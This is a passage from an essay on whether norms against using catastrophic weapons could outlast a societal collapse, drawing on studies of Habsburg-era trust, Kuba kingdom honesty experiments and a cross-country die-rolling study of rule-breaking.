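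If these rough figures are right, revulsion would be strongest while the old weapons still worked and the witnesses were alive. It might have faded by the time anyone could build new ones. In between, the norm would have to last through generations in which nobody could break it and parents had little reason to teach it.

### Norms that outlived their institutions

Economists have found that some norms last for generations after the institution behind them is gone. Becker, Boeckh and colleagues studied the legacy of the Habsburg Empire in *The empire is dead, long live the empire!* (2016). The empire ruled much of central and eastern Europe until it broke up in 1918, and historians describe its officials as fairly honest and hard-working. Its old border runs through present-day Poland, Ukraine, Romania, Serbia and Montenegro, so within each country, people on both sides have lived under the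 same national laws for generations. Becker and colleagues used a 2006 survey to compare people living within 200 kilometres of one another across that border.

People on the former Habsburg side trusted the police and courts more and were less likely to report having to pay them bribes, but the differences were small. An earlier working paper, also called *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!*, estimates that people in formerly Habsburg places were 3.4 percentage points less likely to distrust the police completely and 0.8 points more likely to trust them completely. Those figures come from a simple comparison across 17 countries, but the estimates near the border were very similar. The effect disappeared when the researchers tested imaginary borders 100 kilometres to either side of the real one, which suggests that it was not just a general difference between west and east.

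Becker and Woessmann (2013), in *The Habsburg Empire and the long half-life of economic institutions*, add that the empire left no detectable effect on trust in other people, or in presidents and parliaments. They leave open how the norm survived. They doubt that families alone passed it on, because so many people moved or lost their homes after 1918, and suggest that schools, local officials and everyday dealings within communities also helped. All of these can survive the end of an empire, but the collapse of a whole society would destroy them.

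A study in the Democratic Republic of Congo found nearly the opposite effect. The Kuba kingdom, founded in the early seventeenth century, had courts with juries, a police force and taxes, while the people across the surrounding rivers had no comparable state. In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017) tested 499 people in the city of Kananga, 80 of them Kuba. All of them lived outside the old kingdom, so any difference probably came from norms they brought with them.

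Each participant sat alone in a tent with 3,000 francs in small notes, worth two or three days' wages. For each note, they silently chose one colour for themselves and another for a second party, then rolled a die with black and white sides. They were supposed to put the note in the envelope of whoever's colour came up. Nobody could catch an individual cheating, but a group of honest people would give away about 1,500 francs each. Participants gave away 1,002 on average. The Kuba gave away between 88 and 210 francs less than the others, depending on which groups the researchers compared. The largest estimate comes from only 82 people, and the true gap could plausibly be about 50 to 370 francs. In another game, 10 percent of the Kuba (roughly 8 people) stole money, compared with 3.8 percent of the rest (roughly 16).

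Lowes and colleagues think the Kuba kingdom's institutions had crowded out people's own norms. If courts and police make even badly raised children behave, parents have less reason to teach them to follow rules, and Kuba parents did consider such teaching less important. Similarly, officials who have relied on treaties and inspectors to prevent weapons violations might have developed little conviction of their own, so the best-enforced norms could be among the weakest after a collapse.

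Comparisons between countries suggest the opposite. In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (2016), Gächter and Schulz had 2,568 students in 23 countries roll a die in private and report the result. Students who reported 1 to 5 earned that many units of money, and those who reported a 6 earned nothing. The researchers ranked the countries by corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, using data from 2003, when most of the students were too young to have contributed to these violations.

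| | Average claim |
|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 2.50 |
| Students in countries with less rule-breaking | 3.17 |
| Everyone reports the better of two rolls | 3.47 |
| Students in countries with more rule-breaking | 3.53 |
| Everyone claims the maximum | 5.00 |

The gap between the two groups of students is small, at about 0.23 standard deviations. Honesty was also greater in countries that had put firmer limits on their rulers in the 1890s. People may have learned honesty from old institutions, but people who already valued honesty may also have built better institutions. Lowes and colleagues suspect the second explanation, which would explain why the cross-country pattern differs from their own finding. They accept, though, that the Kuba kingdom may not be typical.

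The three studies measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A state could leave its people more trusting of courts and also less honest when nobody is watching. Together, the studies show that institutions can influence how people behave long after losing their power, but not whether that influence will be good.

### Why honesty may be a poor guide to weapons

People deal with police, courts and neighbours constantly, so they keep practising the norms involved. After 1918, the peoples of the Habsburg Empire soon had new courts and police to deal with. But very few people ever have to choose whether to use a nuclear weapon, and after a collapse perhaps nobody would face that choice for a century. Honesty also mostly concerns people in one's own community, while a restraint norm has to protect enemies. Nobody in these experiments stood to lose more than a few days' wages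 by following the rules.

Average behavior matters less for weapons as well. In the die experiment, Gächter and Schulz estimate that about 16 percent of students in a typical country would claim the maximum whatever they rolled. That share varied greatly between countries but was unrelated to how common rule-breaking was in each. Better institutions seem to have affected people who bend rules a little, but not those who take everything they can. A market can work well with a minority of determined cheats, but that minority could decide the outcome if weapons were powerful enough for a small group to destroy a city, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world. A norm that survived among most people would then offer limited protection unless those people also controlled the weapons.
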